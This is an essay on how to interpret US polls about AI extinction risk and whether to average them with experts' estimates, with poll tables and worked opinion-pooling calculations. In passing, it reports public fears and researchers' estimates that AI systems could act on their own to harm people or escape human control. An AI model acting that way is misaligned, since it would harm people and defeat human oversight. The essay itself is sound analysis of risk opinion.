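# Public opinion in estimates of AI extinction risk: evidence, democratic input, or a measure of attention

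## What the polls ask, and what an aggregate of risk estimates is

Polling firms have asked the public since at least 2023 whether artificial intelligence (AI) might cause the end of humanity. AI researchers and people with a record in forecasting competitions have also estimated the probability of much the same event. Journalists and campaigners quote the two sets of figures side by side, and occasionally someone averages them into a single number for the risk. Whether the public's answers can be used in these ways depends on what the pollsters asked and what the number is for.

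The subject drew unusual attention in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September with a public warning. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what their developers intend, wrote the next day that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than ten per cent. Between 13 and 15 September the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for *Politico*. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called the destruction of humanity by advanced AI "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reported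 that 38% of American adults were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

A writer at the liberal news site Talking Points Memo reported the *Politico* figures but cautioned that nobody should assume majority opinion on this issue is "a good proxy for reality". *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), from the conservative outlet Blaze Media, gives the same caveat about the same poll. The caveat seems right, but it needs an argument. If the poll answers carry no information about the danger, anyone who averages them with specialists' estimates needs another reason to do so. If they carry a little, it would help to know how much.

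### Concern, likelihood, risk and percentage

A person can be very concerned about something she thinks improbable if it is bad enough, as parents are about rare diseases. Extinction is about as bad as an outcome gets, so a respondent who puts it at 1% and one who puts it at 60% can both sensibly tell Quinnipiac's interviewers that they are "very concerned". The 38% who gave that answer may well include both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, also reports worry, which doesn't show how likely respondents think the harm is. Most Americans worry that AI will act on its own to harm people, and more of them worry that people will use it to harm others. The question also covers harms short of extinction. YouGov (2026) asked about advances in AI in general, and had 1,099 adult citizens tick every word that described their feelings. Of these, 54% ticked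 "cautious", 47% "concerned", 23% "scared" and 23% "hopeful".

"Likely" sounds closer to a probability. SmarterArticles reports that in October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo News how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The two polls differ in date, population and event (a destroyed humanity might have survivors), so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of wording. That takes experiments in which pollsters vary only the question. The gap does show that "likely" alone is imprecise, since some people reserve the word for better-than-even odds and others apparently use it for anything they would take seriously.

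Polls can also use "likely" in a relative sense. YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to choose up to three causes from a list that were "the most likely to cause human extinction". Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change with 34% and a pandemic with 26%. This is a ranking, so someone who thinks every cause on the list has a one-in-a-million chance can still honestly choose three.

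The label "a moderate risk" mixes how probable a harm is with how much of it people will tolerate. A 20% chance of rain is a small risk to a picnic, but an airline would be grounded over a 1% chance of a crash. Respondents have to decide for themselves which standard to apply to extinction. Reports of their answers are even less precise. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes *Politico*'s summary that 63% "say AI could destroy humanity one day". But anyone who puts the probability above zero can agree that AI *could* do so, including many of the people who saw less than a moderate risk.

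Other polls from the same months often appear in the same news stories but concern neither the probability nor the fear of extinction. Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) has a yes-or-no question on dangerous uses of AI, such as weapons development and blackmail. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll on whether companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers an AP-NORC survey on the pace of development, which is a question about what people want.

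In the table below, text in quotation marks comes word for word from the questionnaire. The other entries paraphrase the question as the pollster or the press reported it.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Form of answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 Sept 2026; 2,064 US adults | Risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | Level of risk in words | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
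| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 Sept 2026; US adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Very, somewhat, not so, not at all concerned | 38%, 35%, 14%, 11% |
| CBS/YouGov, in CBS News | 16–18 Sept 2026; 2,051 US adults | Worry that AI will act on its own to harm people | Worry | Most worry |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Four days to 20 Sept 2026; 1,277 US adults | Worry that AI firms have not done enough to prevent serious harm | Worry | 73% |
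| AP-NORC, in Los Angeles Times | Published Oct 2026; US adults | Pace of AI development | Too fast, about right, too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| The Argument, in Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Whether extinction because of AI is likely | Likelihood in words | 27% likely |
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026; 1,099 US adult citizens | "Which of the following describes how you feel about advances in artificial intelligence" | Any number of words from a list | 47% concerned, 23% scared |
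| Yahoo/YouGov, in SmarterArticles | Oct 2025; 1,770 US adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | Likelihood in words | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Bullfinch Group | 6–11 Sept 2025; 2,000 US adults | Whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years | Yes, no, unsure | 63%, 17%, 20% |
| YouGov | 14–16 Aug 2025; 1,128 US adult citizens | Causes "most likely to cause human extinction" | Up to three from a list | Nuclear war 55%, climate change 34%, pandemic 26% |

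The figure of 63% appears for three different propositions: that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity (*Politico*), that dangerous uses of AI are possible in the next few years (Bullfinch), and that AI is at least somewhat likely to escape human control (Yahoo). Readers can easily confuse them, or see a trend where there is none. SmarterArticles compares 53% in October 2025 with 63% in September 2026 and concludes that the belief "rose on cue" after the warnings. That may be right, but the two polls used different answer scales. The 53% chose "somewhat likely" or "very likely", while the 63% chose "moderate" or higher. If only answers of "significant" or higher were counted, the second figure would be 37%, and the belief would appear to have fallen.

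None of the questions in the table asks for a percentage. A question such as "What is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that AI will cause human extinction by 2100?" asks for a *credence*, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Hubinger's statement is close to a credence because it gives an event, a period and a lower bound on the probability. The period matters because a person can consistently assign a probability of 10% to extinction by 2036 and 50% to extinction at any time. The *Politico* question is about what AI will do someday and sets no deadline.

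Translating the verbal answers in the *Politico* results into credences requires a number for each label and one for the 37% of respondents who chose something lower or gave no view. The three rows below use invented numbers, none of them absurd.

| Reading | Almost certain (17%) | Significant (20%) | Moderate (26%) | Everyone else (37%) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90% | 10% | 2% | 0% | 18% | 2% |
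| Middling | 95% | 40% | 15% | 1% | 28% | 15% |
| Loose | 95% | 60% | 40% | 10% | 42% | 40% |

The mean in the strict row is 0.17 × 90 + 0.20 × 10 + 0.26 × 2 + 0.37 × 0, or about 18%. So the same poll supports an "average public estimate" of 18% or of 42%. The median depends even more on the translator's choices, because the middle respondent falls in the "moderate" group and the median is therefore whatever number the translator has given to "moderate". In each row, the 17% who answered "almost certain" contribute 15 or 16 percentage points of the mean. The mean therefore depends heavily on taking those people at their word, including people who ticked the top box to register alarm.

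### Whose judgements, and why only judgements

An *aggregate* is one figure that someone computes from many people's credences. The 63% in the *Politico* poll is a share of people, and more precise sampling would not make it a probability of extinction. The poll's margin of error of 2.2 points measures only how far the sample's answers may differ from the population's, and not how accurate those answers are.

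The simplest aggregate is an average. If *n* people hold credences *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, and the analyst gives them weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ that add up to one, the aggregate is *w*₁*p*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ. When groups disagree, the weights largely determine the result. If 1,000 members of the public have credences averaging 30% and 50 specialists have credences averaging 5% (again, invented numbers), equal weight per person gives an aggregate of 28.8%, so the specialists barely change the public's average. Equal weight per group gives 17.5%. Other rules multiply the probabilities instead of adding them, and give different figures.

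Studies of AI risk usually classify the people who give probability estimates by how the researchers found them. A *lay respondent* is someone a pollster questions as a member of the public, regardless of expertise or forecasting record. An *expert* is someone a survey selects for specialised knowledge, such as a machine learning researcher. A *superforecaster* is a generalist with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, where entrants assign probabilities to future events and organisers score them once the outcomes are known. These categories don't fully separate people by knowledge or forecasting skill. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 7% of the adult citizens said they worked in the technology industry and another 8% said they once had, so a lay sample contains some people who know a good deal. An expert on how AI systems work may not be good at estimating the probability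 of what societies will do with them.

Estimates of extinction risk from AI depend on judgement because there is no past rate to measure. For most risks that governments manage, analysts can rely at least partly on past events. They can estimate next year's road deaths from decades of counts. Even asteroid impacts, one of the causes on YouGov's 2025 list, have left craters from which geologists can infer how often large ones occur. Extinction by AI has never happened, nobody would be left to record it, and the technology that might cause it did not exist a few decades ago. Someone therefore has to weigh arguments about how AI systems might behave, analogies with other technologies, and evidence on narrower matters, such as how present systems act in tests, and come up with a number.

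It also takes a long time to learn whose estimates are good. Someone who puts the risk at 1% gives each year without a catastrophe a higher probability than someone who puts it at 50%, but the difference is small if most of the danger lies in later years. Only extinction would vindicate the pessimist, and then nobody would be left to score the estimates. Averaging many people's judgements is therefore understandable, but it leaves open whose judgements to include and what including them achieves.

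### Three uses for one answer

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the reporters behind the Los Angeles Times article that he feared for his job. He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots come back and kill everybody, and said that people relate to it. Suppose someone like him answers the *Politico* question with "a significant risk". One could use his answer, and the thousands like it, in three different ways.

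An analyst might treat the answers as *evidence* about AI. Suppose she puts the risk of extinction at 5%, then raises her estimate to 8% after reading the poll because she doubts that so many people would see a serious risk without good reason. Her update is sound only if the public would have answered differently had AI been safer. Answers that came only from a film don't meet this condition, because the film would have come out anyway. But some respondents use AI every day at work or have read the researchers' warnings, so their answers may depend indirectly on how the technology behaves.

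A legislator might treat the answers as *democratic input*. Suppose he puts the risk of extinction at 1% and the poll does not change his estimate. He still votes for a bill to slow development, because the people who elected him would bear the risk and because 48% of respondents to a Public First poll wanted a pause, while 31% wanted development to continue. His reasoning does not require the public to be good at estimating risk. Senator Bernie Sanders made a similar complaint in September, when he said in a speech reported by Common Dreams that the public has had "virtually no input" into the AI revolution. Questions about preferences are the most useful for this purpose. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and this told a legislator more about what they want than the finding that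 73% were concerned.

A student of public opinion might treat the answers as a *measure of attention and wording*, from which she can learn about Americans, their news and their questionnaires but nothing about AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* is good evidence for this reading. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, and by 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. Since both groups live in the same world with the same AI systems, the difference between these trends must have something to do with what each group reads, whom it trusts or what concern has come to signal politically, even if liberals are also responding to real developments.

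Wording also affects how much Democrats and Republicans appear to differ in their fear of AI. In the *Politico* poll, according to Blaze Media, 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters called the destruction of humanity almost certain. A week later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans described the risks of AI as very serious.

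Attention is separate from belief, and pollsters can ask about it directly. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults conducted in June and July 2026, 76% said they had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI, and 24% said little or nothing. By 20 September, 69% of the Reuters/Ipsos sample had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Yet people can hear a lot about a danger, call it likely and still not have it in mind when they think about politics. Of the registered voters Jain describes, 27% thought extinction because of AI likely, 6% put AI among their two most important issues, and 25% did the first without the second, which leaves only about 2% who did both. Jain goes too far in saying in the title that these voters "don't care", because a voter who is struggling with the rent may leave AI out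 of her top two issues and still care about it a good deal. Still, it seems unlikely that all of the 27% believe extinction is more likely than not in the same way that they believe the rent is due.

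## Two ways to justify an averaged probability

The analyst who treats poll answers as evidence and the legislator who treats them as democratic input may both want one figure that combines the public's estimates with those of experts. Suppose, for illustration, that every expert puts the probability of extinction from AI by a given date at 5% and every member of the public puts it at 15%. The average of the two figures is 10%. The analyst will ask whether what these people know supports 10%, while the legislator will ask whether 10% treats them fairly. A rule for combining probabilities can satisfy the analyst but not the legislator, or the reverse.

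Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, review the main rules for *opinion pooling*, which means combining several people's probabilities into one. They distinguish two sorts of reason for accepting the result. A collective probability has an *epistemic ground* if it reflects the relevant evidence or tracks the truth, and a *procedural ground* if it fairly represents the opinions that went into it. The legislator's reason, that people are entitled to a say, is a *democratic ground*, which is one form of procedural ground. When some people are more reliable than others, they should have most of the influence on epistemic grounds, but procedural grounds might require everyone to count equally, however little they know.

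Dietrich and List also ask whether the collective figure is a compromise or a consensus. In a compromise, people keep their own opinions and use the collective one only when they speak or act for the group, while in a consensus everybody adopts the collective opinion. An average of two surveys is clearly not a consensus, since an expert who said 5% does not come to believe 10% because someone averaged the surveys. It is hardly a compromise either, because committee members accept a compromise figure in order to act together, but survey respondents have never met and have agreed to nothing. This weakens the procedural justification somewhat, because a procedure is easier to call fair when the people it covers know that it exists.

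### Three rules and their axioms

There are infinitely many ways to pool opinions. To choose among them, theorists state conditions, called axioms, that a good pooling rule should meet, and work out which rules meet them.

The *linear pool* is the weighted average from the previous section, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. Two axioms single it out. *Event-wise independence* requires that the collective probability of an event depend only on the individuals' probabilities for that event. *Unanimity preservation* requires that if everyone holds the same opinions, the group holds them too. Aczél and Wagner in 1980 and McConway in 1981 proved that only linear pools satisfy both axioms when there are more than two possible outcomes. A yes-or-no question about extinction has only two, so other rules can satisfy them too.

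The *geometric pool* multiplies the probabilities, after raising each to the power of its weight, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If *n* people give a possible outcome *s* the probabilities *P*₁(*s*) to *P*ₙ(*s*), the group's probability for it is

*P*(*s*) = *c* × *P*₁(*s*)^*w*₁ × … × *P*ₙ(*s*)^*w*ₙ,

where the weights again add up to one and *c* is the rescaling factor. With equal weights, 5% and 15% give √(0.05 × 0.15) ≈ 0.087 for extinction and √(0.95 × 0.85) ≈ 0.899 for no extinction. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives about 8.8%.

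The rescaling helps when respondents' probabilities don't add up to 100%, such as 60% for extinction and 60% against. Pettigrew (2017) points out in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* that linear pools typically pass such incoherence on to the group, while geometric pools always return coherent probabilities. But the rescaling also breaks event-wise independence. Suppose the survey adds a third outcome, in which AI destroys civilisation but leaves survivors. Experts give this 5% and the public gives it 25%, and nobody's probability of extinction changes. The linear pool for extinction stays at 10%, but the geometric pool rises from 8.8% to 9.3%. So whoever writes the questionnaire can change the geometric figure by adding an answer option. Dietrich and List cite protection against this kind of manipulation as an argument for event-wise independence. They also see the axiom as expressing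 the democratic idea that people's opinions on an issue, and nothing else, should settle the collective opinion on it.

Linear pools also have a drawback. Each person's weight must be the same for every event, or the collective probabilities may not add up. A machine learning researcher's estimate of how governments would react to a dangerous AI system therefore gets as much weight as their estimate of how the system would behave.

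Geometric pooling, unlike averaging, satisfies *external Bayesianity*, which requires the same result whether people update on new shared information before or after pooling their opinions. Suppose scientists publish a finding that is ten times as probable if AI will cause extinction as if it won't (a *likelihood ratio* of 10). To update on it, each person multiplies her odds (the probability for, divided by the probability against) by ten. The experts move from 5% (odds of 1 to 19) to 34.5% (10 to 19), and the public moves from 15% to 63.8%. Averaging these new figures gives 49.2%, whereas averaging first gives 10%, which updates to 52.6%. Geometric pooling gives 49.1% in either order. With averaging, the order therefore determines whether the group's probability of extinction exceeds 50%, and Dietrich and List worry that someone could exploit this by choosing when to disclose the information.

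It does so because the weights add up to one. Each person's probabilities pick up the same factor from the finding. The pool raises that factor to each person's weight and multiplies the results, so the factor appears exactly once in the product, as if the group had learned the finding once. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) states this requirement on the weights explicitly. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, call rules with other weights externally Bayesian too, but they define the property only for learning with certainty that some event has happened. That kind of learning multiplies each outcome's probability by 1 or 0, and raising either number to a positive power changes nothing.

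Geometric pools satisfy both external Bayesianity and unanimity preservation, but so do some rules whose weights vary with the opinions. Dietrich and List concede that the further axioms excluding those rules are technical and not very compelling.

The *multiplicative pool* multiplies the probabilities without averaging at all:

*P*(*s*) = *c* × *P*₀(*s*) × *P*₁(*s*) × … × *P*ₙ(*s*).

Here *P*₀ corrects for what people believed before they acquired any information of their own. If they all started from the same probability, called the *prior*, *P*₀ has to be proportional to one over the (*n* − 1)th power of the prior, so that the prior counts once instead of *n* times. For two parties and a yes-or-no question, *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives an equivalent rule, which is to multiply the two parties' odds and divide by the odds of the shared prior.

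The matching axiom, *individual-wise Bayesianity*, requires the pooled probability to be the same whether one person learns something privately before the pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. Dietrich and List prove that multiplicative pools are the only rules that satisfy it.

### Shared and private information

The argument that linear pooling has no epistemic justification starts from the information behind people's opinions. A collective probability reflects the evidence only if the pooling rule combines that information properly, and the proper way to combine it depends on who knows what.

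Suppose first that people have the same information, perhaps after a long discussion, and differ only in how they interpret it. If they agree on a probability, the group has no further information that could justify a different one, so unanimity preservation is reasonable. Any new information reaches all of them, so external Bayesianity is reasonable too. Geometric pools satisfy both axioms, but linear pools violate external Bayesianity unless one person has all the weight.

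Now suppose that each person has private information on top of a common background. Two people start at 1%, find independent pieces of evidence, and each arrive at 15%. Someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would be at about 76%. The multiplicative pool gives this figure, while linear and geometric pools stay at 15%. Giving more weight to the more competent person doesn't combine their evidence, because any weighted average of 15% and 15% is 15%.

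Linear pooling therefore combines information badly whether it is shared or private, and Dietrich and List conclude that linear pools can be justified only on procedural grounds. Geometric pooling is better suited to shared information and multiplicative pooling to private information. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, Taj sees 20 heads in 100 tosses of a coin and Ursula sees 80 heads in 200 other tosses of it. Geometric pooling of their opinions about the coin's bias gives the result appropriate to 50 heads in 150 tosses, which is half of their combined evidence. Multiplying their opinions uses all 300 tosses, but it also counts their shared prior twice unless this is corrected.

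Real groups mostly fall between the two cases, as Dietrich and List acknowledge. Experts and the public read some of the same news, and their private information may be correlated, in which case simple multiplication overstates that information. They may also share errors, which further complicates treating lay estimates as evidence.

The verdict against linear pooling needs one qualification, because Tammet and colleagues identify a circumstance in which averaging gives exactly the right probability. Suppose a claim about "Cambridge" has a probability of 30% if the speaker means the English city and 80% if she means the one in Massachusetts. If the two readings are equally probable, the claim's probability is the average, 55%. In the same way, an analyst who is sure that either the experts or the public have the right probability, and thinks the two equally likely to be right, should answer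 10%. This seems to be an epistemic ground for averaging, though a narrow one. It applies to doubt about whom to believe, and it requires the analyst to assume that the two groups' evidence does not need combining.

### The defence from accuracy

Pettigrew (2016), in *On the accuracy of group credences*, argues that a group's credence should always be a weighted average of its members' credences, for reasons of accuracy and not fairness. He defends this only for a credence that summarizes the members' opinions, not one that summarizes their combined knowledge. For example, suppose two historians work in different archives, and a controversial theory is certainly true if each archive holds a certain document. Each finds hers but thinks it very unlikely that the other has found hers, so both doubt the theory. The group's credence is low as a summary of their opinions, but it should be high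 as a summary of their combined knowledge.

His argument has three premises. The first is that accuracy is what makes a group's credence good, and that a suitable scoring rule can measure it. One such rule gives a credence *x* a penalty of (1 − *x*)² if the claim is true and *x*² if it is false. Under every rule he allows, people expect the lowest penalty from their own credence. The second premise is that a group should not hold a credence if every member expects some alternative to be more accurate. The third is a theorem. If the group's credences are not a weighted average of the members', there is a weighted average that every member expects to be more accurate. If they are a weighted average, there is no alternative that every member expects to be at least as accurate.

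Suppose someone gives the two invented groups a collective figure of 20%. The public expects 15% to be more accurate, because that is its own credence. The experts also expect 15% to be more accurate than 20%, because it is closer to their 5%. So both groups can object to 20%, but they can't jointly object to 10%, because moving it closer to one group's credence moves it further from the other's.

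This is a good argument, but it has limits. Pettigrew leaves the initial weights open, and on a yes-or-no question every figure from 5% to 15% is a weighted average with some weights. The geometric pool's 8.8%, for example, results from weights of about 62% for the experts and 38% for the public. More importantly, the argument concerns accuracy as the members expect it, so if both groups are badly wrong, they will prefer a badly wrong figure to the right one. Elkin and Pettigrew find a "contractualist flavor" in the approach, since it is legitimate to ascribe a credence to a group when the members have no reason to complain. That sounds more like a way to represent opinions fairly than a way to find the truth.

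They report a second accuracy argument that doesn't depend on what members expect. If people disagree, the squared error of their unweighted average is always lower than the average squared error of their individual estimates. In the example, if extinction does not happen, the squared errors for 5% and 15% average 0.0125, and the squared error for 10% is 0.0100. If it does happen, the figures are 0.8125 and 0.8100. So an official who knows nothing about AI and would otherwise choose a group by tossing a coin can expect a lower squared error if she uses the average. She might do better still by finding out which group is more reliable, but the theorem can't be used to find that out.

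Elkin and Pettigrew counter this with a result about deference. Suppose the official would adopt the experts' figure if she heard only from them, and the public's if she heard only from the public. She cannot then adopt the average after hearing both if she thinks the two might disagree. If she heard 5% from the experts and expected the public's figure to be higher on average, she would also expect the average of the two to be above 5%, so 5% could not have been the right credence for her to adopt after hearing only the experts. She must therefore expect the public's figure, on average, to equal the experts', whatever the experts say, and the reverse must also be true. Both conditions can hold only if she is certain that the two figures are the same.

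Defenders of linear pooling also have a reply to the objection from external Bayesianity. In a case from Elkin and Pettigrew, Daniel and Fang are equally expert and start with equal weights, but Daniel thinks it very likely that a horse called Sugar won a race and Fang thinks it very unlikely. Then a newspaper reports that Sugar won. Daniel's track record is now better, so his weight should go up, whereas external Bayesianity requires the weights to stay the same. Raiffa showed in 1968 that a linear pool gives the same result whether the updating comes before or after the pooling, if each person's weight changes in proportion to the probability they gave the news beforehand.

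This reply also works for the earlier finding with a likelihood ratio of 10. Suppose the finding had a 50% probability if extinction was coming and 5% if not. The public then thought it more probable than the experts did (11.75% against 7.25%), so the weights should shift from 50–50 to about 62–38 in the public's favour. The weighted average of the updated figures is then 52.6%, the same as averaging before updating. But the reply succeeds only for weights that measure reliability, because a citizen's entitlement to a say doesn't shrink when a news report surprises her.

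Others doubt that aiming for accuracy justifies averaging at all. Kinney (2022), in *Why Average When You Can Stack?*, argues that if accuracy is all that matters, one should where possible combine the statistical models behind people's credences rather than the credences themselves. This advice has limited use for AI extinction, since few lay respondents have a statistical model of it. Pettigrew himself favours a different rule when one person learns from the opinion of an equally well-placed peer. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, argue that a multiplicative rule is uniquely privileged in this case, because it makes the order in which she consults her peers irrelevant. So the disagreement with Dietrich and List is smaller than it first appears, and averaging is better suited to describing what a group thinks than to learning from what its members know.

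### One pair of estimates, four answers

The table gives four results for the 5% and the 15%. The third assumes a sample of 100 experts and 1,000 members of the public.

| Rule | Result | What it assumes lay people know | What it assumes they are owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, equal weight per group | 10% | Either group is equally likely to be right, if the ground is epistemic | As a group, the same influence as the experts |
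| Geometric, equal weight per group | 8.8% | The same information as the experts, which they interpret equally well | Nothing in particular |
| Linear, equal weight per head | 14.1% | Nothing, if the ground is democratic | Individually, the same influence as an expert |
| Multiplicative, shared prior of 1% | 48% | Evidence that the experts lack | Nothing in particular |

The 48% is the most surprising figure, since it is more than three times either group's estimate. Moving from 1% to 5% requires the experts to have evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 5.2, and moving from 1% to 15% requires the public to have evidence with a ratio of about 17.5. If these are independent, they multiply to about 91, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into odds of about 0.92 to 1, or 48%. Anyone who quotes this figure is claiming that the public has much stronger evidence of extinction than the experts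 do and that the experts haven't taken any of it into account, though it is hard to think what that evidence could be.

The result also depends heavily on the prior. With a shared prior of 5%, the experts' evidence is neutral on balance, so the multiplicative pool equals the public's 15%. With a prior of 10% it falls to about 7.7%, and with a prior of 50% to about 0.9%, since both groups must then have found strong evidence against extinction. Nobody knows what prior a survey respondent started from, if she had one. The calculation also treats each group as one source of evidence. If each of the 1,100 people had independent evidence, the odds in favor of extinction would have more than 1,300 digits.

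Justifying the geometric pool's 8.8% requires a different fiction, that experts and the public have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it. That might be roughly true of a citizens' panel that had spent some days with the experts, but it isn't true of people a pollster has just phoned. Giving both groups equal weight also assumes that they interpret the information equally well. An analyst who doubts this can give the experts more weight, which brings the figure closer to 5%.

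Both linear pools involve a judgment about how much each person's opinion should count, though they can look like neutral arithmetic. In the pool that gives 10%, each expert has ten times the influence of each member of the public, because the 100 experts as a group get the same weight as the 1,000 lay people. Anyone who defends this weighting on epistemic grounds has to explain why ten is the right ratio, when it would have been twenty if the pollster had interviewed 2,000 people. To defend it on democratic grounds, they would have to explain why experts deserve extra votes.

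### One person, one weight

The 14.1% weights every respondent equally, but it doesn't quite follow the democratic rule of weighting everyone in the population equally. The analyst has added 100 experts to a sample that should already contain them in their proper proportion, so experts are heavily over-represented. If the public sample is representative, the democratic rule gives the public's own figure of 15%.

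The 14.1% is very odd if it is read as a claim about reliability. The public has 91% of the weight only because more of its members answered. On Tammet and colleagues' reading of an average, that weight means the public is ten times as likely as the experts to have the right probability. Equal weight per person makes sense as a democratic rule because it doesn't depend on reliability. Voters don't have to show that they know anything, and they keep their vote however often they have been wrong.

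Performance weighting instead gives more weight to people who do well on test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. There are no past human extinctions to test people on, so the analyst has to assume that skill on other questions carries over. The justification is still clearly epistemic, because the weights should change whenever new results come in. If lay respondents did better than the experts on the test, they would get more weight.

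Equal weights can also be justified on epistemic grounds, so the weights alone don't show which justification someone relies on. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a case by the philosopher David Christensen in which two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. If they have the same information and are equally good at arithmetic, neither has a reason to trust her own answer more, and Christensen holds that they should give the two answers equal credence. This depends on the friends being equally reliable. If one turned out to be bad at arithmetic, the other could reasonably give her answer less weight. Experts and lay respondents are not equally reliable on the technical parts of AI risk, though they may be closer to equal on what governments and voters will do.

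Averaging credences is also an indirect way to respect what people want. Elkin and Pettigrew report that when everyone has the same values and expects one option to be better than another, the group's averaged credences will favour that option too. Of the rules that return a single probability, only linear pools guarantee this. The guarantee fails when values differ. For example, Jasper and Kamal are thinking of seeing a film called *Ocean*. Jasper thinks it is probably a nature documentary, which he would enjoy, and Kamal thinks it is probably a heist film, which he would enjoy. Each would hate the other kind but thinks the film is worth the risk. On their averaged credences the two kinds are equally likely, and by either man's tastes they should stay at home. Similarly, experts and the public might both support a slowdown in AI development for different reasons, while the average of their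 probabilities gave a legislator a case against it.

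## When a lay estimate counts as evidence

Averaging the public's estimates with the experts' to get closer to the truth makes sense only if the public's estimates carry information about AI.

### The likelihood-ratio test

The analyst in the first section could raise her estimate after reading a poll only if the public would have answered differently had AI been safer. The likelihood ratio from the previous section can be applied to polls as well as scientific findings, and it measures how far the answers meet this condition. If the ratio is 1, the poll is not evidence, whether the pollster interviewed 100 people or 100,000.

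For extinction, the claims to compare are about the size of the risk, because an extinction in 2050 can't influence what people told Public First in September 2026. Their answers can depend only on present facts that make extinction more or less probable, such as how hard AI systems are to control. The analyst went from 5% to 8%. Suppose her 5% came from weighing two pictures of AI, a dangerous one with a 20% risk and a milder one with a 2% risk, and she gave the dangerous one a probability of one in six. To reach 8%, she has to raise that probability to one in three. This moves her odds on the dangerous picture from 1:5 to 1:2, which takes a likelihood ratio of 2.5.

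So she must think the poll result is two and a half times as probable in the dangerous case as in the mild one. That ratio is hard to justify for a survey sent out days after a widely reported resignation and public warnings from inside the AI companies, when many people would have expressed alarm in either case. If she thinks a result like this had an 80% probability in the dangerous case and 70% in the mild one, the ratio is about 1.14 and her estimate rises to only 5.3%.

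An analyst who treats public alarm as evidence of danger must also treat public calm as evidence of safety. Before the poll, she can't expect it to raise her estimate on average, since she would then already have reason to hold a higher one. If she would have dismissed a calm result as public ignorance, she can't justify citing an alarmed result as evidence.

Philosophers have had a similar debate about the "common consent" argument, which holds that most people's belief in God is evidence that God exists. Kelly (2011), in *Consensus Gentium*, defends a modest version of the general idea. He thinks we can infer a belief's truth from its popularity only if its truth is part of the best explanation of why people hold it. Suppose someone frames the butler for a crime so well that the whole town reasonably believes the butler is guilty. The person who framed him should give the town's belief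 no weight, because he knows that people would hold it whether or not it was true. So lay fear of AI could be reasonable and still be no evidence to someone who knows where it came from.

Kelly adds that a rival explanation only has to be plausible, not proven, to weaken the evidence. Rival explanations for fear of AI are easy to find, and include films, headlines and a general distrust of big companies. People may also be picking up on a real danger, but each of these explanations makes their fear weaker evidence of it.

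Polling more people doesn't help with this. In *The Consensus Gentium Argument*, Meierding applies Bayes' theorem to the argument from common consent and expects better worldwide polling to vindicate it. Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. But a poll measures only the share of people who hold a belief, and the likelihood ratio also requires the share who would hold it if it were false, which a poll can't measure.

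### Symptoms and reactions

As noted in the first section, a poll may mainly reflect what people have read. It might still be indirect evidence about the risk if journalists publish more warnings when the danger is greater. Kelly calls other people's beliefs a "proxy" for the evidence and experience behind them. An analyst who has read the same warnings no longer needs the proxy, and if she counts the poll as further evidence, she counts the warnings twice.

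Kelly thinks other people's opinions still have some value. John Stuart Mill had called them "second-hand evidence", useful only as a reason to look for the arguments behind them. Kelly replies that a thinker who has found those arguments may still have misjudged them, so it is worth knowing what others made of the same material. This reply works well when ten people have worked on the same exam question, but less well for AI risk, where most respondents have at best seen a summary of the researchers' arguments.

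A poll is also evidence of how the public would react to AI, which matters to a forecast because whether AI destroys humanity depends partly on how AI systems behave and partly on what voters, customers, workers and governments do about them. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 3% if governments regulate AI strictly and 6% if they don't, and gives strict regulation a 30% probability. Her overall estimate is 0.3 × 3% + 0.7 × 6%, or 5.1%. If she then reads the Quinnipiac finding of broad support for independent safety standards and raises the probability of strict regulation to 40%, her estimate falls to 4.8%.

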